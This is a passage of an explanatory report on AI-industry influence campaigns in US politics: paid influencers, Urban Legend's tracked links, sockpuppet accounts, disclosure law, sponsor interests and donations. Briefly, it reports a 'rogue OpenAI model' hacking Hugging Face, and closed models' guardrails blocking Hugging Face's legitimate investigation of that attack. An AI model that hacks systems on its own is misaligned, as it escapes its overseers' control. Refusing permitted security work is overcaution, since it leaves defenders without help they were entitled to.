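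SM4, a marketing agency working on the campaign, and similar agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of the WIRED report, gives one of the scripts. The speaker has "just learned" that China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI, worries that it could get her children's data, and ends by saying she is on America's team. Some creators accepted, while others refused because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to make their lifestyle videos political.

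Build American AI paid 5 cents a view for its sign-up advertisements, and at that rate $5,000 buys 100,000 views. A creator with a million followers may well reach more people than that. The creator's message also sounds like a friend's passing thought and reaches people who would skip a political advertisement. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reports that the vendors courted creators with left-of-centre audiences. Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, and the report's title goes further than the public evidence, since OpenAI and Palantir both deny funding the network.

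Some of the posts were labelled as advertisements but did not say who had paid for them. On 1 April an Instagram creator with 1.4 million followers posted that the country must invest in American technology, and marked the post as an advertisement. The Insider later found that she had edited it to credit Build American AI.

Other campaigns are harder to trace. Starting on 15 January 2026, the day after Trump formally approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, about a dozen conservative accounts on X attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill, introduced by Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, would let Congress review sales of advanced AI chips to American adversaries, much as it reviews arms sales.

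Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* compared their wording. Eight accounts wrote about winning or losing the AI race, and seven claimed that the bill would "strip" Trump of his power. Two made the same mistake of typing "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I, which is hard to do without copying from another text. Several posts were also wrong about the bill. One blamed it on "degenerate Democrats", though every sponsor was a Republican. Others suggested that it would help China get chips, when it would let Congress block chip sales to China.

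The shared typo is good evidence that the posts came from a common text, but not that anyone paid for them. Model Republic acknowledges that like-minded people may have shared talking points. It suspects a paid campaign partly because several of the accounts had joined earlier campaigns linked to Influenceable, a firm that, according to The Texas Tribune (2023), recruits young conservatives to promote films and political causes without disclosing the business relationship. Mast accused Nvidia of using "paid minions", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, though nobody had shown that Nvidia paid anyone. Nvidia did not respond to Model Republic's questions.

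The posts also cited the race to oppose a bill that would have made it harder for China to buy American chips, whereas Wang and the American Edge Project had cited it to urge the United States to pull ahead of China.

Johnston reports in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* that a similar cluster of posts attacked a Florida bill on large data centres a month later. In both cases the posts appeared within 27 hours. Johnston finds the match suspicious, but two clusters are too few to rule out chance.

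### How Model Republic traced the Urban Legend campaigns

Model Republic found stronger evidence of payment in November 2026. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell examined the links in posts instead of their wording. Urban Legend, a marketing firm, pays creators when readers click a link, sign up or donate, so it has to record which creator sent each reader. When a reader clicks a creator's shortened link, the browser briefly visits an address at mycreator.studio, which records a code for the creator and the campaign and then forwards the reader to the promoted article.

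Dowdell searched X for posts whose links took this route and found more than 8,000. Most had nothing to do with AI, but among the rest he identified at least two dozen AI campaigns involving more than 80 influencers over more than a year. The campaigns' most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and that the Trump administration was right about China and chips. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI.

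Several things connect the address to Urban Legend. Links on another of the firm's domains, which WIRED identified in 2022, were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. Many of the links lead to pages with the tag "urban_legend" in their web addresses. The day after the investigators contacted the firm, influencers' new links switched to a different domain, according to Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China*. Urban Legend declined to comment, but it very likely controls the redirects.

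The method can therefore show when a creator used one of Urban Legend's tracked links and for which campaign. It can't show how much the creator earned, which may be nothing if nobody clicked the link. It also misses campaigns by other firms and paid posts without links, which would include the posts against Mast's bill if anyone paid for them. TechRadar's *Days after Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned, journalists unearth covert influence operation* puts the influencers' combined following at about 14 million, but many people follow more than one of them, and most followers never see a given post.

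The links also do not show who the final client was. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group with ties to David Sacks. This is weaker evidence of who paid, because anyone can pay to promote someone else's article. Several campaigns praised Nvidia or the sale of its chips to China, but the investigators found no conclusive link to the company.

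Nvidia stood to gain from those posts, but so did others, including the websites that published the articles and wanted readers. Some of these sites also seem to have sold space. Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted articles as sponsored, and Upward News, which sells paid editorials, ran an unsigned piece praising chip sales to China less than two and a half hours before the first tracked link to it appeared. The attacks on OpenAI also make a single client unlikely. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, whose policy arm would therefore have little reason to pay for them.

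### Anonymous accounts

The audience finds out least about accounts that hide who runs them. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, linked Leading the Future to several sockpuppets, which are accounts whose owners pose as somebody else. A joke account called "Doomers are dumb" appeared on X ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers in Nevada in July 2025. The account started posting about AI in October, about when the group began to campaign in public. It picked fights with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI sceptic who had started posting about AI on the same day.

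The two accounts may therefore have staged a quarrel. "Jonathan Doomer" was the more troubling because it posted violent images and claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away. A sponsor who ran such an account could make real critics of AI look dangerous. These dates alone would prove little, since many people began arguing about AI online that autumn. The link to the super PAC remains a claim by two reporters.

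Leading the Future has admitted a connection to one deceptive method. In spring 2026 Johnston found that a contractor for Build American AI was using AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. The super PAC replied that an outside vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had dropped the vendor, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry. The explanation could be true, since a sponsor that works through agencies and their contractors can lose track of what they do in its name, but a sponsor can also use them to avoid blame.

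### The investigators' own ties

Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies and presses them on safety. Tyler Johnston, who wrote about the Florida posts and the sockpuppets, also works for the group. The group says it takes no position on Mast's bill, but it has more reason to look for hidden campaigns by AI companies than by safety advocates. It did publish the data behind the Urban Legend investigation, so others can check the links.

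Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has ties to Anthropic, which funds political opposition to Leading the Future. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties may have influenced Transformer's decision to write about the supporter list, but they can't affect the Google and Meta figures on which the article depends.

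Much of what the public knows about the influencer campaigns comes from the Midas Project and from Taylor Lorenz, who wrote the WIRED report after someone offered her money to take part in one. Most other coverage repeats their findings, so fewer people have independently checked them than the number of headlines suggests.

### What sponsors have to disclose

American law requires different disclosures from sponsors of advocacy advertising depending on the kind of organisation that pays and whether the message concerns a candidate, a product or a policy.

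Super PACs disclose the most, because they must regularly report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes the reports. Transformer used this data to find that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. A donor can still stay hidden by giving to a non-profit that gives to a super PAC, because the report lists only the non-profit. The Los Angeles Times found millions of dollars from undisclosed donors in the network that Anthropic supports.

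A 501(c)(4) group such as Build American AI files a public tax return each year listing its total income, spending and highest-paid contractors, but it can withhold its donors' names. With extensions, the return may not appear until almost eleven months after the year ends, when a campaign may already be over. If Build American AI carried out its eight-figure plan, the $500,000 from Leading the Future would cover at most 5% of the cost.

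Television advertisements must identify their sponsors. Broadcast stations must also keep public records of who bought time for messages about national legislation and how much they paid. Streaming services have no such duty. In either case, a group like the American Edge Project can give its own name without mentioning the companies that fund it. Google and Meta publish what political advertisers spend on their services, usually as a range, so outsiders could estimate the cost of Build American AI's list.

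The Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides are the closest thing to a general rule for influencers. Under the guides, anyone who endorses a product must clearly disclose a payment that the audience wouldn't expect. It is unclear whether this applies to policy messages. The Commission's power covers deception in commerce, and a post against a bill on chip exports doesn't sell anything. The courts also protect political speech more strongly than commercial speech. But the guides define a product broadly enough to include a company or an industry, so paid praise for Nvidia, or for American AI, might count.

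Even where the guides apply, a label such as "ad" is often enough. Viewers of a shampoo video can see whose product it is, but viewers of a video about China's AI ambitions may learn from the label only that someone paid, not who.

Texas took a stricter approach in 2024. After the campaign that The Texas Tribune exposed, the state's ethics commission adopted rules requiring disclosure of paid political posts. But state rules probably do little about posts on a bill in Congress.

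The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to report what they spend on contacting federal officials and preparing those contacts, but not what they spend on messages to the public, even ones that urge people to call Congress. In 2007 the Senate dropped a proposal to make firms report paid grassroots campaigns.

These omissions can give a misleading picture of how much the AI industry spends to influence policy. OpenAI reported spending $560,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, and Anthropic reported $360,000 (Axios, 2025). Nvidia reported $620,000 for the second quarter (Axios, July 2025). Build American AI spent about as much as any of them on sign-up advertisements alone, and its planned advertising budget was at least 17 times OpenAI's first-quarter lobbying spending. None of that advertising has to appear in a lobbying report.

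## Who pays for the campaigns and what each sponsor wants

Sponsors can leave their advertising budgets out of lobbying reports, but they are usually open about the policies they want. Nearly all of them assume that America must beat China in AI, but they ask for very different things. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, wants Washington to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia, which designs the chips, wants to sell them there. Other sponsors cite China when they ask for data centres, looser copyright rules, defence contracts or an end to state AI laws.

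Speakers took several of these positions at a single conference in Washington, and Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* called the race an "all-purpose card" that can support almost any policy. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, argued there that beating China should come before regulating AI safety. Navrina Singh, the chief executive of the AI governance company Credo AI, argued that America would lose if businesses and consumers did not trust its safety rules. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

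Most sponsors ask for policies that would also help their own business.

| Sponsor | Business | Request | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designs and sells AI chips | Fewer export controls; no broad limits on open-weight models | Chinese customers, and more organisations that need chips to run their own models |
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models | Tighter export controls; no federal override of state AI laws | Chinese rivals with fewer chips, and a reputation for caution |
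| OpenAI | Sells access to closed models | Data centres, copyright relief, government use of AI, federal pre-emption | Cheaper computing and data, a large customer and fewer rules |
| Microsoft | Sells cloud computing and software | Freedom to release and use open-weight models | More customers for its cloud, and cheaper models to offer them |
| Palantir | Builds AI systems for armies, agencies and companies | American dominance in military AI; open-weight models | Defence contracts, and cheaper models to build on |
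| Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in technology start-ups | Light national rules instead of state laws; open-weight models | More valuable investments |

### Nvidia and Anthropic on chip sales to China

The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. The Trump administration has since loosened them. At the time of the Axios conference, it planned to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell some chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, which would give the government a financial interest in the sales too.

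Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the conference that selling these chips to China "is mortgaging our future as a country". He thinks chips may be America's only remaining advantage in AI. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" describes a strategy in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a military with superior AI. Anyone who expects AI to become that powerful soon has a strong reason to delay China, even by a year or two.

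Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks has defended this view by arguing that Chinese companies that build on Nvidia's chips depend on an American supplier. If they cannot buy American chips, he argues, they have to buy Chinese ones, and their money helps Chinese chipmakers improve and eventually compete abroad.

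The disagreement depends heavily on how quickly people expect AI to advance. If AI is likely to give one country a decisive military advantage within a few years, delaying China matters far more than Nvidia's lost sales. If AI spreads gradually through the economy over decades, it matters more which chips and software the world uses. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who told the conference that he measures success by market share, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

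Anthropic's interest is less direct than Nvidia's, but Chinese developers with fewer chips would be weaker competitors, and Anthropic would not lose chip sales to export controls because it sells no chips. It also has a grievance against the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The Indian Express reported that in June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of stealing its intellectual property through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

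AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, disagreed with Amodei at the conference but said that AMD's most advanced chips are under export control "and they should be". She added that America should also try to get its AI technology used around the world. Supporting limits on AMD's own products went against the company's immediate interest, but Su conceded little because the limits already existed and she wanted room to sell its other products.

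Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia's campaign for access to China, once said "China will win the AI race" and later called Chinese open models "excellent" (Fortune, 2026). These remarks fit badly with the slogan in Scale AI's advertisement, but they help the case against export controls, because the controls look less useful if China is doing well despite them.

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive while the board looks for a successor. Huang left after reports of two affairs, one of them with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026), US authorities have concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies,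 and Washington has investigated whether Megaspeed helped China obtain restricted chips. The board had said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*.

Huang's departure may weaken Nvidia's influence on export policy, because he was close to Trump and personally argued for selling to China. It does not affect whether export controls slow China's AI developers or help its chipmakers. Nvidia still has a commercial interest in the Chinese market.

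### OpenAI's submission to the White House

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan. The proposals mentioned China more than 30 times and OpenAI used it to support every one of them, according to Transformer. OpenAI asked for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright limits on training data and federal pre-emption, meaning national laws or rules that override the states' own AI laws. It said it wanted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" to prevail over authoritarian AI from China.

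OpenAI would benefit from all of these policies even if China had no AI industry. It needs data centres to train and run its models, government agencies are potential customers, and it would save money if it did not have to pay for copyrighted text or comply with different laws in different states. Anthropic's position on export controls, by contrast, would make little sense without a rivalry with China.

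Some of the requests could still help America compete with China. The case is strongest for data centres, because AI developers need enormous computing capacity and access to chips is one of America's main advantages. If slow permits delayed construction, China could benefit.

The argument that strict copyright rules would help China is weaker. Chinese developers are unlikely to ask American publishers for permission, so a strict rule would raise costs mainly for American companies. But much of that money would go to American authors and publishers. The rule would help China only if the payments, or the loss of material that owners refused to license, slowed American developers enough to matter. The companies claiming that this would happen are also the ones with the most to lose from a strict rule.

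Pre-empting state laws with one national law would lower legal costs for companies that now follow many of them. Chinese laboratories mostly avoid these state laws by working in China. But higher legal costs don't necessarily delay better models. To show that state laws threaten America's lead, OpenAI would have to estimate how much they slow its research.

### Defence suppliers and venture investors

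Palantir makes the military argument most bluntly. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that either America owns AI or its adversaries, China and Russia, do, and that "we have to dominate and set the rule of law". Like Scale AI, Palantir pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and it won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion during the same period, according to Transformer.

The serious argument behind Karp's slogan is that other armies will adopt AI whatever America does. If AI helps them find targets or plan operations faster, an American refusal to use it would put American soldiers at a disadvantage and would not make war less automated. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to invest in AI but a weaker reason to buy from Palantir, and it does not establish how much the Pentagon should spend.

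The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz uses the race to argue against regulation. In an essay opposing AI safety rules, its co-founder Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". In 2024 the firm paid for stopsb1047.com, a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The site urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

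Andreessen Horowitz has invested in many technology companies, including OpenAI, so it would gain from almost anything that lets the whole industry grow faster. Its best argument is that complicated rules may protect the giants that regulators are trying to restrain, because a start-up with ten employees can't afford the lawyers that Google can. This argument did not fit SB 1047 very well, because the bill concerned powerful models that few start-ups can afford to train.

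Several of these sponsors also have former colleagues or business partners in the administration. Krishnan was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, has advised Karp. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to the inauguration, as did Karp and Sam Altman personally. These ties make it easier for the sponsors to be heard, but they do not show that officials adopted a policy because of them. Krishnan, for example, probably agreed with his old firm about AI before he joined the government.

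### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In July 2026, makers and users of open-weight models had two reasons to worry about Washington. The Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models over alleged theft of American technology. Lawmakers had also proposed a "kill switch" for AI models after a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to AsiaOne (2026). A developer can't switch off copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, as it can with a closed model on its own servers.

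The theft allegations concerned distillation. That week the White House alleged that Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

On 22 July more than 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, wrote to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to oppose an outright ban. They argued that restricting access to models from abroad would weaken American start-ups and could hand the AI giants a monopoly. The start-ups had a financial interest, because many small companies build products on models that others have trained, and a free model costs them much less than a rented one.

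Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the French AI developer Mistral. Microsoft "shepherded" the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), but Huang became its public face. He shared it in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views.

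The signatories wrote that America's leadership would depend on an open ecosystem that reaches every part of the economy, rather than on one leading model. This is close to Sacks's definition of winning. They argued that open-weight models put pressure on prices, free customers from depending on one supplier and let organisations use AI without training a model from scratch.

They also tried to answer the safety objection. They conceded that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them makes each one a point of failure for the country.

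Hugging Face had just used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on its own machines, to investigate the attack, because safety guardrails on the closed models it tried first had blocked the work. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control. But developers of closed models could also solve the problem by loosening restrictions for trusted security teams, and attackers can use the same open model.

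The signatories asked the government to help start-ups get computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They defended distillation as a common technique and asked for targeted measures against unlawful copying instead of sweeping limits.

The letter never names China, and comes closest when it warns that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". The omission was convenient, because the sanctions under discussion were about Chinese companies, which few American executives would want to defend in public. A company that wants cheap Chinese models to stay available can argue for openness in general. However, most of the letter's requests would help American developers of open models, so the signatories may simply have been more interested in those developers. The letter also appeared while China's leader, Xi Jinping,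 was promoting openness in AI, which Fortune thought undermined the coalition's message.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign the letter at first. These leading sellers of closed models would have gained most from a crackdown, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. Altman soon said he wanted the US to win "both in open source and proprietary models" and was glad to see the letter, according to The National. Elon Musk also supported it without signing.

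OpenAI then signed. By 3 August the list had grown to more than 270 names, including Google, Amazon, Scale AI and Musk's SpaceX, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic is not on it. OpenAI may have given up little by signing. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned Washington about the risks of strong Chinese open models, and a company could sign this letter and still support action against Chinese developers that copy American models unlawfully.

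Nvidia and Microsoft had clear reasons to lead the effort. Organisations that run their own models need chips, or a cloud company that has them, so open-weight models can bring Nvidia and Microsoft business no matter who trained them. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had also argued publicly that open models running in customers' own data centres would help control the cost of AI. But Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, whose closed models compete with open ones, so it had financial interests on both sides.

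### The donors to Leading the Future and Public First Action

Leading the Future, the super PAC behind Build American AI, launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. It said it would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses Federal Election Commission data. Marc Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz accounted for $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Together these four supplied more than 99% of the money. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000.

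Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists only one donation from January to March, $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz's management company, attributed equally to the firm's two founders. The super PAC also earned $225,222 in bank interest. It spent $13.4 million, including $5 million each for Think Big, an affiliate that focuses on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which focuses on Republicans. It finished March with $51.1 million.

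Over the election cycle, the network of super PACs raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a campaign-finance tracker. Half the spending supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining 22%, or $8.2 million, opposed one Democrat, the New York state lawmaker Alex Bores, who had backed AI regulation.

The network has claimed much more money than these filings show. It told NOTUS (2026) that the super PACs and their allied non-profits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* also gives $125 million as Leading the Future's funding, but the super PAC itself had received about $50.3 million by the end of 2025.

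The roughly $100 million in the launch announcement may have included pledges. Andreessen Horowitz's second $25 million arrived in February 2026, and the Brockmans had pledged a second $25 million. Adding both to the $50.3 million gives about $100 million. The other half could instead have gone to Build American AI, which these filings don't cover. These explanations are guesses, but a sponsor that wants to impress candidates has an obvious reason to announce the largest total it can.

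The Brockmans never paid the second $25 million. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give it and called the matter "so much of a distraction". OpenAI says the first donation was personal.

Public First Action, on the other side, opposes federal pre-emption. Anthropic, its only disclosed donor in March 2026, had raised its contribution from $20 million to at least $40 million by October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Scripps News puts Public First Action's total at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

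Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group with ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), though some news reports call it a political action committee. Such groups generally don't have to disclose their donors, so the public doesn't know who gave the other $40 million. One of the super PACs, Public First PAC, raised about $3.4 million between April and June 2026, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees.

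At the end of June, Leading the Future had $31.5 million in the bank and Public First PAC had less than $500,000. These figures understate the money on Anthropic's side, because most of it is in the non-profit Public First Action. If Scripps News has the total right, Public First Action has raised about as much as Leading the Future's whole network of super PACs. Leading the Future's side also has undisclosed money, in Build American AI, so outsiders can't tell which side has more.

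The Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that wants stricter campaign-finance laws, counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Its report *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats the donations as one industry's effort to get the policies it prefers. But the total includes money from Anthropic and from Andreessen and Horowitz, much of which pays for opposing campaigns.

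### Do the sponsors believe what they say?

Commercial interest explains much of what the sponsors ask for, but it can be used to explain almost any position. If Anthropic opposed regulation, critics would say it wanted to avoid the costs. Since it supports regulation, critics can say it wants rules that hurt smaller rivals more than they hurt Anthropic. Because the same motive fits both positions, it can't predict which one the company would take.

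A fairer test is to predict a company's position from its business, then check whether companies in the same business agree. Chip sellers pass fairly well, since Nvidia and AMD both want to sell more chips abroad, but developers of closed models do not. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products, compete for the same customers and are both preparing to sell shares to the public. However, OpenAI asked the White House for federal pre-emption, while Anthropic has given tens of millions of dollars to a group that opposes it.

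Anthropic's position could also cost it money. Reuters points out that federal safety requirements could reduce AI companies' profits by delaying new models or forcing changes to them, and state laws could do the same. Anthropic's spending to preserve such laws is some evidence that it believes in them. Its founders were researchers alarmed by the pace of OpenAI's work, so their concern about AI came before their financial interest in the company. But strict rules may cost Anthropic less than its rivals if it already does much of the testing they would require, and a reputation for safety may attract customers. Its support for export controls is poor evidence either way, because it would want Chinese rivals to have fewer chips whether its motive was safety or profit.

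Nvidia's best-known positions all favour more chip sales. It may sincerely believe that China will become more dangerous if it builds its own chip industry, and Sacks, who doesn't sell chips, makes the same argument. Outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia would still believe this if selling to China lost it money.

The large cloud companies are harder to classify because their interests could support either position on export controls. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed stronger controls. These companies buy enormous numbers of chips and compete with Chinese AI developers, so they might have welcomed rules that kept chips away from China. But strict controls could also complicate their business around the world.

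Even if every sponsor were sincere, their policies and investments would still tend to match, because people also invest according to their beliefs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that the free world's survival depended on staying ahead of China in AI, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He profits if people act on his essay, but someone who believed it would have made the same investments. Similarly, Alexandr Wang took on military work at Scale AI when investors doubted it would pay.

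Brockman's position on regulation is the hardest to judge. He wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", and in September 2026 he and five other executives signed Trump's voluntary safety agreement, which commits their companies to work with independent auditors. But Leading the Future, which he helped fund, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and several candidates it supports campaign against "heavy-handed" regulation. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, says executives like him pay "lip service" to regulation because they know what the public thinks. Leading the Future's spokesperson says it wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework".

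Brockman may want one set of national rules and no state laws, or he may want as few rules as possible and prefer not to say so, and his donation fits either motive. It would be easier to tell which he wants if Leading the Future spent money to pass a federal bill with binding safety duties and penalties for companies that break them, including OpenAI.

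## What the campaigns have changed in Washington

Washington has adopted many of the policies that AI companies and investors paid to promote, but they did not necessarily cause those decisions. For example, on 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, an instruction to federal agencies that had needed no vote in Congress. Many technology investors wanted the order revoked, but Scale AI's advertisement ran the next day, too late to influence the decision, and the Republican platform had promised to revoke it the previous summer.

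Crediting a campaign with a policy requires some sign that officials would otherwise have decided differently, such as a draft that changed after a sponsor objected. There is evidence of that kind for a phone call to the president in May 2026, but very little for advertisements.

### The argument of "When the Chips are Down"

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim make the fullest case that companies persuaded Washington that it was in an AI race with China, in "When the Chips are Down", which one of them summarised in Transformer. They trace the race story from China's 2017 AI plan to the lobbying of 2025 and argue that technology companies raised the Chinese threat whenever they wanted something, from military contracts to lighter regulation. Officials then adopted the companies' language and often their policies. Elsewhere, Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, concluding that the story of China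 racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a line quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

Their evidence consists of testimony, essays, policy submissions, donations and the job histories of officials. It shows convincingly that companies used the argument when it helped them, as does a 2018 Associated Press photograph of Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his congressional testimony. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes the notes, which suggested that if asked about breaking up Facebook, he reply that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

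The evidence that the companies persuaded anyone is weaker. Officials who already feared China would have used the same words as the companies, and the companies would have had good reason to copy the officials. He and Heeks reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war" between the two countries and found that officials and policy commentators largely drive the idea, because they see AI's military uses as central to national security. They also report critics' view that the idea serves technology firms and defence contractors.

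The Biden and Trump administrations also used the race story to defend opposite policies, such as Biden's restrictions on chip sales to China and Trump's loosening of them, so something else must explain why their policies differed. One speaker at a Brookings discussion in June 2026 doubted that the race motivates most American policy and thought people overuse the idea because it is simple.

### The export controls of October 2022

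Advertising does not seem to have played any part in the Biden administration's export controls of October 2022. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces them to a few officials who had overlapped at the Georgetown research centre CSET and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the National Security Commission on AI, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers.

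Technology executives did have some influence on this group. Eric Schmidt's commission had recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021. Three weeks before the controls appeared, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said at a summit held by Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that financed CSET, also had close links with Anthropic.

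Few companies seem to have stood to gain much. American chip and equipment makers lost sales, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and Anthropic had no product on the market. The officials' own convictions seem a better explanation. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials had been "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from winning at AI, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed in 2021 and 2022 into a worry about China.

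Some restrictions would probably have come anyway. The Commerce Department stopped Intel from selling processors to Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015 and put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. The 2022 controls were much broader, and their breadth may well have depended on the few people who thought AI would be decisive.

Commercial pressure is easier to see when policy later loosened. Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy journal, argues that Washington's consensus on putting national security above selling key technology to rivals is breaking down, partly because American technology companies want customers abroad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a sign that the US government has not consistently pursued the AI race.

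### The veto of SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz's stopsb1047.com campaign did not persuade California's legislature. Both houses passed the AI safety bill by wide margins in August 2024. The Assembly had weakened the bill earlier that month, but mostly in ways Anthropic had suggested. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, a claim opponents of state rules often make alongside the race argument.

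Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he left out of his message. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Newsom also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Fear of losing those companies, or of offending his own party, would explain the veto at least as well as a website would. A year later he signed a lighter bill by the same author, Scott Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. The argument about the race with China was no weaker in 2025, so what the bills required probably mattered to him.

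### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The AI Action Plan is the decision that most closely matches the sponsors' requests. It opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, the plan aims to remove regulatory barriers, build data centres faster, discourage state AI laws and have the government, above all the Pentagon, buy AI faster. OpenAI and Scale AI had asked for most of this in the spring.

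The sponsors did not get everything they wanted from the plan, and some were bound to be disappointed because they disagreed among themselves. OpenAI wanted looser copyright rules for training data, but the plan has no copyright provision. The plan backs open-weight models, which compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. It also recommends stricter enforcement of chip export controls, which Nvidia did not want.

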